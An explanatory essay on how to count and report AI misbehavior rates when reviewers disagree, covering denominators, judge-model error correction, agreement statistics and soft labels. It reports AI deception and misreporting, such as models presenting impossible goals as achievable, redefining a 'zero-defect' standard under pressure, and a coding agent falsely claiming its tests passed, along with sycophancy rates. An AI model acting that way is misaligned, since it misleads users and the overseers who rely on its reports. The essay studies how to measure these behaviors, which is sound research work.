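# Reporting how often AI systems misbehave when reviewers dispute what counts

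## What a misbehavior rate counts and how it is produced

A misbehavior rate is the share of an AI system's replies, conversations or users for which the system did something its developer or an auditor counts as wrong. These rates typically measure deception or sycophancy (agreeing with people or praising them more than the facts support). Developers publish such rates for their own models, as do outside auditors for models they didn't build. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's chatbot, behaved sycophantically in 9% of the conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance.

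A misbehavior rate is a prevalence, the epidemiologists' word for the share of a population that has a disease. For AI systems, it means the share of a stated set of messages, conversations or users that has a given property. Changing the set or the property can change the rate, even if the model's behavior stays the same.

### Units and denominators

The choice of unit alone can change a rate several-fold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures describe what people write rather than how the model behaves, but the arithmetic is the same. Each person sends many messages and is counted if any one of them qualifies, so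 the rate per user is usually higher, unless a few very heavy users write most of the qualifying messages.

OpenAI also gives two figures for suicide risk, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, which differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure covers explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from each difference.

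A rate can also be based on views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a policy. By this measure, one forbidden image seen by 100,000 people counts as much as 100,000 forbidden images seen by one person each.

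A misbehavior rate also depends on its denominator, the set of conversations it is a share of. Anthropic's 9% is a share of 37,657 conversations, or roughly 3,400 sycophantic ones. Those 37,657 were about 6% of some 639,000 sampled conversations, so about 0.5% of all sampled conversations both sought guidance and drew a sycophantic reply. This is not Claude's overall sycophancy rate, because the published count leaves out any sycophancy in the other 600,000 conversations. Among the guidance conversations, the rate was 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. A headline could accurately report 9%, 0.5%, 25% or 38%, provided it also gave the denominator.

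### From a definition to a percentage

Every misbehavior rate starts with a definition of the misbehavior. Anthropic describes sycophancy as agreeing too much with a person's perspective when the assistant should challenge it. That definition is too short to settle most cases, so someone has to turn it into a rubric, the written instructions reviewers use to decide what to count. Anthropic's criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear.

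Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and used a classifier to pick out those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labeled these conversations as a judge model, which is a language model that labels another model's outputs according to a rubric. One Claude model was therefore grading others. Staff revised the grading instructions several times and checked a small subset of results by hand, using conversations that people had agreed to share. For an earlier study of 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, Anthropic had also piloted its definitions on a public set of chats and measured how much human labelers agreed with one another.

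When several people label each item, their labels have to be combined. Pinterest, for example, checks its judge model against the majority of three human labels per item. The last step is to estimate the rate, which can be a simple division. Pinterest's estimate takes more work because the company deliberately oversamples content that its safety models score as risky, then reweights the results to represent all content views.

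People make choices at every one of these steps, but only the definition and the rubric determine what the number measures. Dell and Rambachan (2026) state explicitly in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, a lecture on AI-generated data in economics, that the researcher chooses the measurement process, for instance by writing a careful rubric that settles the edge cases and having experts apply it.

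An invented audit makes a convenient running example. An auditor samples 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and asks five reviewers, for each one, whether the reply is sycophantic. The votes come out like this:

| Reviewers answering yes | Conversations |
|---|---|
| none | 9,300 |
| one | 400 |
| two | 150 |
| three | 80 |
| four | 40 |
| five | 30 |

This table does not yet give a rate because the auditor still has to decide what to do with the 670 conversations on which the reviewers disagreed.

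### Four sources of doubt

Some of the uncertainty in a published rate is sampling error, which comes from examining a sample instead of every case. An ordinary confidence interval measures only this error. In large studies it is very small. With about 38,000 graded conversations, a rate of 9% has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 percentage points either way. More data reduces sampling error further but does not reduce the other uncertainty in the rate.

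Judge-model error can be far larger. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge model that monitored customer-facing transaction agents in live use. The judge caught about a fifth of the defects, and on one of the data sets it flagged nothing. A 0% flag rate from such a judge could come from a clean system or a bad one, and finding out which requires independent human labels.

Human reviewers also make careless mistakes. They skim a long conversation, miss the sentence that matters, or click the wrong button. A mistake is careless in this sense if the reviewer would correct it on a second look. Adding reviewers helps because several people seldom make the same careless mistake on the same item.

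A label is disputed when careful, informed reviewers still disagree after a second look because more than one reading is reasonable. OpenAI asked psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians to rate whether replies to people in distress were desirable, and agreement between them ranged from 71% to 77%. Slips must explain some of the disagreement, but with clinicians as raters they are unlikely to explain all of it, and a larger sample would not remove the rest.

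Organizations do not always separate judge errors from borderline cases, sometimes for good reasons. Dobi and colleagues report that when Pinterest's policy experts review items the judge model wrongly flagged, they usually find material close to the policy line and rarely find harmless content. Pinterest still counts these items as measurement error because it wants its metric to follow the written policy strictly. A company can do that if it has a written policy and staff with the authority to interpret it. For sycophancy, no one outside the company that wrote the rubric has that authority, and an auditor who counts every borderline case as a judge error settles the dispute only by how they classify the cases.

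### What agreement figures can and cannot show

The usual check on labels is whether reviewers agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which is how often two reviewers give the same answer. In the invented audit, it averages 96.9% across all pairs of reviewers.

The high agreement rate mostly reflects the 9,300 conversations in which nobody saw a problem. When a behavior is rare, nearly any two reviewers will agree on almost every item. Two reviewers who read nothing and each flag 2% of items at random would still agree on about 96% of them (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02).

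Cohen's kappa tries to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often reviewers use each label. In the audit, 1,250 of the 50,000 votes are yes, or 2.5%, so two random votes would match with probability 0.975² + 0.025², about 95.1%. The extension of kappa to more than two reviewers gives a value of about 0.36. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) cites a convention that values under 0.4 indicate discordance. If we pick a yes vote at random, the chance that another of the five reviewers also voted yes on that conversation is only 37%.

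Kappa has its own weakness with lopsided data, though. Zec and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomized individuals or whole communities. Almost every trial fell into the first group. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* attributes the problem to how kappa corrects for chance agreement. When most cases really are of one kind and skilled raters say so, kappa treats their agreement as chance.

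Zec and colleagues recommend a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one label dominates. It was 0.88 for their trials and is 0.97 for the invented audit, but that high value doesn't show whether a given conversation was flagged correctly. When misbehavior is rare, the vote table is more useful than any of these coefficients.

Judges can also agree with each other and still be inaccurate, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), two judge models from different companies used the same rubric to sort 5,000 replies into five categories. They agreed on 74.8% of replies, with a kappa of 0.67, which is high by the usual convention, but each judge picked the correct category only about 58% of the time.

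### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a judge model's error rates are known, simple algebra can undo their average effect. To measure them, researchers compare the judge with a reference label, the label they treat as correct, on a smaller set of items. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. The judge's flag rate is then a mixture of hits and false alarms:

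flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) credit this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. They add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about both the judge's error rates and the sample.

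Suppose a judge model flags 200 of the 10,000 conversations, or 2%. It has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% when checked against a narrow reference label that counts only blatant flattery. The corrected prevalence is 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%.

When the behavior is rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the corrected figure. Dobi and colleagues note that at a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. In the worked case, lowering the specificity from 99% to 98.5% halves the corrected figure, to 0.6%. Specificity is hard to estimate that precisely. With 500 hand-labeled non-cases, an estimate of 99% is uncertain by about 0.9 points either way, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 2.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the calculation becomes unstable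 when the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small. The units must also match. *Catching One in Five* measured its judge's sensitivity per pattern of defect, but the formula needs it per turn of conversation, so the paper offers its corrected figures (three to six times the flag rate) only as an order of magnitude.

More hand-labeling would ease all of these problems. If the judge and its 200 flags stay the same but the reference label is broadened to include replies that merely agree too readily, the judge's measured accuracy changes. Its sensitivity falls to 50% because it misses most of these milder cases. Its specificity rises to 99.5% because some of its former false alarms now count as hits.

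| | Narrow reference label | Broad reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99.5% |
| Flags that are hits | 101 | 152 |
| Flags that are false alarms | 99 | 48 |
| Cases the judge missed | 25 | 152 |
| Corrected prevalence | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The raw flag rate was 2%. Correcting it against the narrow definition lowers it, while correcting it against the broad definition raises it, and the algebra is right in both cases. If every narrow case is also a broad one, about 50 of the same flagged conversations count as the judge's mistakes under the narrow definition and as correct flags under the broad one. The formula removes the judge's departures from the reference label, so it moves the reported rate toward the rate given by whichever reference label the researcher chose.

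Newer estimators share this dependence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many judge labels, and gets steadier failure rates by limiting how bad the judge can plausibly be. The truth it estimates is the verdict of an "oracle", such as a human expert. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) handles judges whose error rates differ between populations, but it also needs calibration data with labels that somebody has accepted as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human disagreement is either absent or already resolved by an agreed procedure. They acknowledge that where annotators systematically disagree, the quantity to estimate may have to be a distribution of human judgments instead of a single true rate.

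## When reviewers disagree because the label is unclear

When three of five reviewers call a reply sycophantic and two don't, the two may have skimmed it, or all five may have read it closely and still disagree about what counts as sycophantic. The vote count is the same in both cases, but having the reviewers reread the reply resolves the disagreement only if it came from skimming.

### Kinds of disagreement

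*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes raters' errors from two faults in the task. A task is ambiguous if it gives raters too little information to settle on one interpretation, and vague if it doesn't make clear where the boundary between labels lies. In the paper's example of ambiguity, raters judge whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may hear a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may hear a slur from the Second World War. Yes and no are each correct under some reasonable interpretation, so both belong to the item's response set, but a majority vote keeps only one.

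Reviewers labeling sycophancy face both ambiguous and vague cases. Suppose a user asks "So I was right to leave?" and the chatbot says yes. If a reviewer can't see what the user said in earlier chats, the case is ambiguous because they lack the information to judge the answer. If the chatbot calls a decent poem wonderful, the reviewer has all the information they need, but the case is vague because nobody has defined how much praise is too much.

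Reviewers can also agree on all the facts, including how strong the praise was, and still disagree about whether anything is wrong with the praise. Such principled disagreement occurs among experts. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, a 2026 comparison of clinicians' practices with chatbots' behavior, reports that one expert thought sycophancy "helps" because some situations call for validation. Another said it "can hinder because it doesn't challenge thinking". Several thought it depended on timing, and that agreement became a problem if no challenge ever followed.

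Part of that split is over what "sycophancy" means. The experts used it to mean affirming a client's views or plans, which can be useful. Anthropic defines it as agreeing too much, which is always a fault. A shared definition would remove some of the disagreement, but it wouldn't settle how soon a counselor should start challenging someone in distress.

### Finding out which kind it is

An auditor can ask the same reviewer to rate an item again some weeks later, supply missing context, or have the reviewers talk. Each kind of disagreement should respond differently:

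| | Second rating by the same reviewer | More context | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Answer changes | Little effect | Someone concedes a mistake |
| Ambiguity | Answer mostly stays | Answers converge | Reviewers find they had pictured different situations |
| Vagueness | Close cases flip back and forth | Little effect | Reviewers agree only by picking a line |
| Principled disagreement | Answer stays | Little effect | Each understands the other's reason and rejects it |

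No single column is enough to tell whether reviewers disagreed because the label was unclear. A reviewer might change their answer on the second rating because of a slip or because the case is borderline, and two reviewers might agree after a discussion only because one deferred to the more senior.

Some disagreements that look deep are simple mistakes. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, a 2026 study of how language models engage with people's views, judge models sometimes labeled a reply as validating the advice-seeker when it had validated someone else in the story. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to state who the user was and to require a short explanation for each label, which let them check which person the label referred to.

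Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate how much of a judge model's error comes from the task. Once they have reference labels, they give the judge's instructions to two new annotators with relevant expertise, a small sample and no time limit. If these people also depart from the reference labels, the task is probably responsible for some of the judge's departures too. On an ordered scale, the method treats a miss of one step as a boundary error and a larger miss as a misunderstanding of the concept. For each type of error:

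task-driven share of the judge's errors = human error rate / (human error rate + judge error rate)

If the new annotators miss by one step on 10% of items and the judge on 15%, the formula attributes 40% of the judge's one-step errors, or 6 points of the 15, to the task. The formula is more a convention than a measurement. It would attribute half of a judge's errors to the judge even if the judge erred exactly as often as careful experts. The method also can't separate vagueness from principled disagreement, because doing so would require asking the annotators for their reasons.

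### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

These problems affect the 9% sycophancy rate that Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic used a classifier to select guidance conversations, leaving out requests for facts or general opinions, and sorted the selected conversations into nine domains. Health and wellness made up 27%, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

Anthropic warns that its judge model may have miscategorized conversations. The conversations that staff checked by hand were ones users had shared through a feedback button. These may differ from a random sample, so the judge could have been more or less accurate on the rest.

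The wording of the four grading criteria matters too. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't, and people pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral under pressure when it has heard only one side. That may be right, but the rubric could also contribute, because one criterion is holding a position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that criterion in a conversation where nobody challenges it.

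Anthropic built synthetic relationship scenarios to train its next models because relationships had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. It then gave the new models the opening of real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the drop, since much else changes between models.

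The two domains with the highest rates, where the label is also hard to apply, account for a good part of the overall 9% rate. Relationship conversations contribute about 3 percentage points (12% of conversations times a rate of 25%). ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), which quotes a fuller version of Anthropic's report, puts spirituality at less than 5% of guidance conversations, so it contributes less than 2 points even at a rate of 38%.

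### Two hard cases for sycophancy

Suppose a person draws three tarot cards and asks a chatbot whether they mean she should go back to her ex, and the chatbot reads them as a hopeful sign. Anthropic's report, as ThePrint quotes it, describes Claude as sometimes "playing the character of fortune teller" and going along with the predictions people would like to hear. One reviewer could say the chatbot did nothing wrong, since she asked for a tarot reading and got one. Another could object that she was really asking what to do with her life, and the chatbot gave her the reply she was hoping for.

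There is evidence for both views. In Fortune's *We talked to 12 tarot card readers who are using AI* (2026), researchers who studied tarot readers write that interpretation is the whole point of tarot, which suggests that a chatbot interpreting cards is doing the job properly. But they add that AI often knows little about the person's history or situation. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that people increasingly treat chatbots as all-knowing authorities on personal questions. Participants who donated their chat histories were often unaware that they treated chatbots this way, and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis.

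More context would help, since the woman may have said that she was only playing, or that she would text her ex tonight if the cards were good. An auditor could also rerun the request with gloomier cards. If the chatbot still finds good news, it is telling her what she wants to hear, even by the standards of tarot. But if it reads the cards faithfully and she is about to act on them, more facts about the conversation won't settle whether it should step out of the role. That depends on how to weigh her freedom to consult the cards against her interests.

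The other case is the one-sided account. A man describes a fight with his partner, and the chatbot replies that the partner is "definitely gaslighting" him, which is Anthropic's example of an overconfident verdict. Like the chatbot, the reviewer has heard only his side. *FIGS* (2026), a test set for sycophancy in longer conversations, has a separate class called calibrated validation, where the user is correct on the main question and so deserves agreement. That works because the conversations are synthetic and their makers decide who is right, but nobody knows who is right in a real transcript.

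Suppose the partner's messages later turn up and show that the man was right. A reviewer who counts only mistaken agreement would withdraw the label, but one who counts agreement beyond the evidence would keep it, because the chatbot had no basis for "definitely" when it wrote the word. The new context therefore resolves the ambiguity only under the first definition. If the chatbot had written only "that sounds really hurtful", the reviewers would also face a vague case, since there is no obvious boundary between sympathy and taking sides.

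### Two hard cases for deception

Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods, such as an invented book title, with no sign that they had the right answer available. Many philosophers would not call this lying, because a lie ordinarily requires an intention to mislead. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison argued that warning the public mattered more than getting the linguistics right. "Lie" is a reasonable word for a warning, but it would be a poor label for a researcher who wants to know whether a model misleads people strategically, because ordinary errors would far outnumber the strategic cases.

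*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) gives models software tasks with impossible or conflicting requirements and asks for written reasoning along with each answer. It counts a response as deceptive if the reasoning acknowledges the conflict, a sign that the model noticed it, but the answer still presents the goal as achievable. If the reasoning never mentions the conflict, the label is "hallucination or capability failure".

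Across seven models, with no added reward or pressure, 49.9% of these responses were deceptive and 2.0% were failures. Merging the two categories would raise the rate only to 51.9%, so the dispute about intent hardly matters here. But models nearly always noticed the conflicts in these tasks. In everyday question answering, unwitting errors could easily outnumber deceptive responses. The test also relies on the model's written reasoning, so if a model noticed the conflict but didn't mention it there, its response would be counted as a failure.

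A coding agent, a model that carries out many steps of work with software tools, might report that all tests passed when its log contains no test run. Reviewers with the log should agree that the report is false. They may still disagree about whether it was deceptive if the agent was relying on another agent's false report, or if the record of its earlier steps had dropped out of the text it was working from. An auditor can avoid much of this disagreement by counting only claims of completed work that the log contradicts. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar check of claims against test results, logs and deployment records. This narrower label doesn't cover intent, but a team that only wants to know whether it can trust its agent's reports doesn't need it to.

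### The argument against a single prevalence

These cases support a more general argument:

1. A rate requires a rule for deciding which items count.
2. Neither the meaning of the word nor the purpose of the measurement narrows the reasonable rules down to one.
3. The remaining rules give materially different counts.

If all of this is true of a label, the behavior has no single correct prevalence, and better measurement won't produce one.

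A study needs a rule for what counts even if it averages reviewers' votes, because somebody has to choose the reviewers and write their instructions. Researchers already use "sycophancy" for different sets of behaviors. Cheng (2025) includes excessive agreement, flattery and validation. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) combines eight items into scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. An excited reply that disagrees with the user would score high for excitement but low for uncritical agreement, and Anthropic's four criteria don't mention excitement.

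Each label has to be checked to see whether the counts differ materially. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues has two types of task. In the first, the requirements are impossible to meet. In the second, the user openly asks for help misleading others, for instance by faking test results. The researchers call helping with the second type "passive deception", but someone else might call it complicity, since the model hides nothing from its user. Without added reward or pressure, GPT-5.5 gave 3 deceptive responses to the 120 impossible tasks and helped with 53 of the 120 open requests to mislead. Its deception rate over all 240 tasks is therefore 1.3% if only unrequested deception counts and 23.3% if complicity counts too. Liu and colleagues sensibly report the two types separately. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 1.7% under either rule, because it helped with none of the open requests.

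### Can statistics recover a true label?

One objection is that the reviewers' votes are noisy signs of a true label, which statistics can recover. The standard method comes from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979 for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patient. It assumes that each item has a true class, that each reviewer has fixed error rates, and that reviewers err independently of one another once the true class is given. In its simplest form, with five interchangeable reviewers, it gives

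chance of k yes votes = C(5, k) × [p × s^k × (1 − s)^(5 − k) + (1 − p) × f^k × (1 − f)^(5 − k)]

where p is the prevalence, s is the chance that a reviewer flags a true case, f is the chance that a reviewer flags a non-case, and C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of five. The algorithm starts with a guess at the error rates, works out how likely each item is to be a true case, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats until the numbers settle.

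Fitting this model to the invented audit's vote table gives a prevalence of about 3.7%, more than twice the 1.5% from a majority vote. It also implies that each reviewer catches only about half of the true cases. A conversation with two yes votes out of five has a 96% probability of being sycophantic under the fitted model, because false alarms are so rare in it that two on the same conversation would be very unlikely. The model therefore attributes the three no votes to reviewers missing the sycophancy.

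Reviewers who saw no misbehavior may have missed it, or they may have read the conversation carefully and applied a narrower definition. In the second case, the model counts a difference of opinion as error. The model also predicts about 10 unanimous conversations, while the table has 30. That gap would be expected if some cases were blatant and others mild, so it gives some reason to doubt that there is just one hidden class. Giving each reviewer their own error rates might improve the fit, but a reviewer with a different definition would still appear inaccurate. Guerdan and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier method for removing noise from ratings, since differing answers can carry meaning. The hidden-class model suits questions whose answer doesn't depend on the reviewers, such as whether a long log contains a test run.

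### Can an expert settle it?

Another objection is that experts can settle disputed labels. To validate their automatic judge, Liu and colleagues had two researchers independently label 100 responses, 50 to impossible requirements and 50 from the other type of task. The two agreed on 92% of the first group and 90% of the second, and a third researcher settled the nine disagreements. The team then compared three candidate judge models with the final labels and chose Kimi-K2.6, which matched 94 of the 100.

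Adjudication presumably caught some slips, and it held all three candidates to the same standard. But the settled labels treat the nine contested responses like the other 91. The judge would score 94% whether its six mismatches were all among the nine or all among the 91. In the first case, it made no errors on the clear responses, and its six mismatched labels may just be those of the researcher who lost the argument. In the second, it got six clear responses wrong.

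In one of the benchmark's examples, a user demanded proof that a system had no defects, which the available tests couldn't provide. Under pressure, GPT-5.5 defined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the tests' scope, and concluded that the system qualified. Liu and colleagues treat this as deceptive because the model never clearly stated that it had changed the standard. Another careful reader could reply that the new definition was visible in the plan. It is unclear how prominently a model must disclose such a change, so the adjudicator has to decide. Pressure raised GPT-5.5's deception rate on impossible requirements from 2.5% to 55%, and if many of those responses also redefined the goal, much of the increase depends on that decision.

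An adjudicator's decision carries more weight when the adjudicator has the authority to interpret the rules, as Pinterest's staff do with Pinterest's policy. A third researcher without that authority only adds another opinion. Some projects also mix sources of authority. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, uses a human's label where one is available and the consensus of two judge models where it isn't.

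### Can the purpose settle it?

The best objection is that the purpose of a measurement determines what to count. Sometimes it does, as when the team checking its coding agent needs to count false reports, whatever caused them. The purpose can also make a dispute irrelevant. Anthropic wanted to know which domain to work on first, and relationships would still outrank spirituality if the count excluded every tarot reading.

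However, some readers of a published rate have other purposes. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), researchers coded sycophancy as present in 87% to 98% of voice conversations, depending on the experimental condition, but found no association between sycophancy and changes in people's opinions. Those rates might be useful to a reader worried about flattery but are of little use to one worried about persuasion.

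Agreeing on a label's purpose may not settle which cases it covers. Anthropic says it aims to protect people's wellbeing. In its report, as quoted by ThePrint, it asks Claude both to respect users' autonomy and to push back when something seems not to be in their best interest. In the tarot case, these instructions conflict. Evidence about harm could narrow the disagreement. If most people who followed chatbot tarot readings regretted it, the case for counting the readings would be stronger, but reviewers would still have to decide how much regret justifies overriding what someone asked for.

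### What a stipulated rate measures

An auditor can always stipulate a definition, which partly answers the argument. Once the rubric settles the edge cases, the share of conversations that meet it is well defined, and auditors can estimate it as precisely as their sample and judge allow. Guerdan and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem with a rule that labels a comment derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has one correct label, but if the list is bad, the count may still be a bad measure of derogatory comments.

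A rate based on a stipulated definition measures only how often that definition is met. Anthropic's 9% estimates how often Claude's guidance failed four particular criteria. It is not evidence about whether a requested tarot reading is sycophantic, because Anthropic had to decide that in its rubric before counting. Another auditor could grade the same 37,657 conversations with an equally reasonable rubric and report a different percentage without either being wrong.

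## Counting with graded labels instead of yes or no

An auditor who doesn't want to pick a single definition can record the share of reviewers who say a reply meets the label, instead of a yes or no. If two of five careful reviewers call a reply sycophantic, the auditor records 0.4 for it. The published figure then reflects the dispute, which a majority vote would hide, though it doesn't settle it.

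### Soft-label and threshold prevalence

The soft label of conversation i, written p_i, is the share of reviewers, from 0 to 1, who would apply the label to it. A soft label of 0.4 for sycophancy means that 40% of reviewers would call the reply sycophantic, not that the reply is 40% sycophantic. Five reviewers might all vote yes on trivial flattery and split over something much worse.

Auditors can turn the soft labels of N conversations into a rate in two ways:

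soft-label prevalence = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

threshold prevalence = (number of conversations whose p_i is at or above a cutoff) / N

In the invented audit, 1,250 of the 50,000 votes are yes, so the soft-label prevalence is 2.5%. The threshold prevalence depends on the cutoff:

| Cutoff | Conversations that count | Threshold prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (at least one yes) | 700 | 7.0% |
| 0.4 (at least two) | 300 | 3.0% |
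| 0.6 (a majority) | 150 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 (at least four) | 70 | 0.7% |
| 1.0 (unanimous) | 30 | 0.3% |

The average of these five percentages is exactly 2.5%, the same as the soft-label prevalence, because each conversation adds its soft label to the average. For example, a conversation with three yes votes passes three of the five cutoffs, so it adds three fifths of a conversation. Soft-label prevalence therefore gives every cutoff equal weight, while a threshold prevalence uses only one. A developer looking for replies worth checking might choose a cutoff of 0.2, and a regulator deciding on fines might want one close to 1.0.

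The average alone doesn't show whether reviewers disagreed, so readers also need the distribution of votes. Suppose all five reviewers had voted yes on 250 conversations and no on the other 9,750. The soft-label prevalence would still be 2.5%, and so would the threshold prevalence at every cutoff, so the auditor could publish 2.5% without further explanation. In the actual vote table, only 150 of the 1,250 yes votes come from conversations where all five reviewers voted yes, while 400 come from conversations where one reviewer voted no.

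### Whose votes they are

Soft-label prevalence is the rate an auditor would get, on average, by drawing one of the five reviewers at random and having that person label all 10,000 conversations alone. Here it is 2.5%. This definition is easy to explain, but the figure depends on who is on the panel. Clinicians, chatbot users and the developer's own staff could each produce a different figure for the same conversations.

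Reviewers on the same panel can differ greatly in how many conversations they flag. The vote table is consistent with five reviewers who each flagged 250 conversations, but also with five who flagged 100, 150, 200, 300 and 500, or between 1% and 5% of the total. In the second case, replacing the strictest reviewer with another lenient one would noticeably lower the published rate.

An ordinary confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of reviewers. For the audit, the uncertainty from sampling conversations is about 0.2 percentage points either way. If the five reviewers flagged between 1% and 5% of conversations, as above, and the auditor treats them as a random sample from a larger pool, the uncertainty from sampling reviewers is about 2 points either way. Labeling another 100,000 conversations with the same five people wouldn't reduce this second uncertainty.

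Using more reviewers would reduce the uncertainty due to reviewers, even with the same total number of votes. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes a data set called UPHELD that spreads the work across many people. Professional writers composed dialogues on everyday subjects such as planning a trip or fixing a printer. Language models then wrote alternatives to individual turns, and five annotators per alternative judged whether it was a reasonable continuation. No annotator judged more than 2,000 continuations, so the 30,715 sets of five labels come from at least 77 people. If 80 reviewers as varied as those in the invented audit shared its 50,000 votes, the uncertainty due to reviewers would fall from about 2 points to about 0.4.

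The drawback is that different people then vote on different conversations. One reply may get three yes votes and another only one just because the first went to stricter reviewers. These differences mostly cancel out in the average over thousands of conversations, but an auditor comparing two particular replies should give both to the same people.

### Slips when the behavior is rare

Soft labels preserve reviewers' careless mistakes along with their real disagreements. When a behavior is rare, reviewers' false alarms inflate its measured rate, just as a judge model's do.

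Suppose the chatbot never flattered anyone, and each reviewer clicked yes by accident on 0.83% of conversations. We would then expect about 400 conversations with exactly one yes vote (10,000 × 5 × 0.0083 × 0.9917⁴), which matches the audit. Accidental clicks could therefore explain almost all the conversations with exactly one yes vote, but not the rest of the table. They would produce about 7 conversations with two yes votes, and the audit has 150.

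Slips at this rate would account for about 0.8 percentage points of the 2.5% soft-label prevalence. Missed sycophantic conversations would offset little of this, because if about 1.7% of conversations deserve a yes, there are nearly 60 harmless conversations for each sycophantic one. If the behavior occurred in half of all conversations, equal slip rates in both directions would cancel out.

An auditor can check by asking the 400 lone objectors to reread their conversations, which takes less than 1% of the work that went into the original 50,000 votes. The auditor should mix in other conversations so that reviewers can't tell they were outvoted. If 300 of the 400 withdraw their yes, the soft-label prevalence falls to 1.9% and the share with at least one yes falls from 7.0% to 4.0%, while the majority figure stays at 1.5%.

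Rechecking only the yes votes would bias the rate downward, since votes could only change from yes to no. The audit also has 48,750 no votes. If reviewers changed 0.5% of them on a second look, that would add about 244 yes votes and nearly undo the reduction. Reviewers should therefore also reread a random sample of their no votes.

### Too few reviewers

Threshold prevalence also changes with the number of reviewers per conversation, even when all of them come from the same panel. If the auditor had collected only one or three of the five votes, chosen at random, the expected results would have been:

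| Votes per conversation | Soft-label prevalence | At least one yes | Majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Only the soft-label prevalence doesn't depend on the number of reviewers. Adding reviewers raises the "at least one yes" rate, because each one is another chance for an objection, and lowers the unanimous rate, because each one might disagree. Two audits that both report how often "a reviewer objected" aren't comparable if one used three reviewers and the other five.

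The majority rate depends on how many reviewers are on the panel. Suppose exactly 20% of a large pool of reviewers would object to each of 1,000 conversations. A majority of the pool wouldn't call any of them sycophantic, but a single reviewer would flag about 200, a majority of three reviewers about 104, a majority of five about 58, and a majority of fifteen about 4. Chance can only raise the count for these conversations, because the full pool would count none of them. Small panels also miss some conversations with soft labels above one half. When a behavior is rare, though, most contested conversations tend to have soft labels below one half, so small panels usually make the majority rate too high.

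The auditor can estimate how much too high the 1.5% is by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the vote table. The fit suggests that the majority rate would be about 1.2% with an unlimited number of reviewers. That estimate depends on the shape of the curve, so it is better used as a warning that the 1.5% is too high than as a replacement for it.

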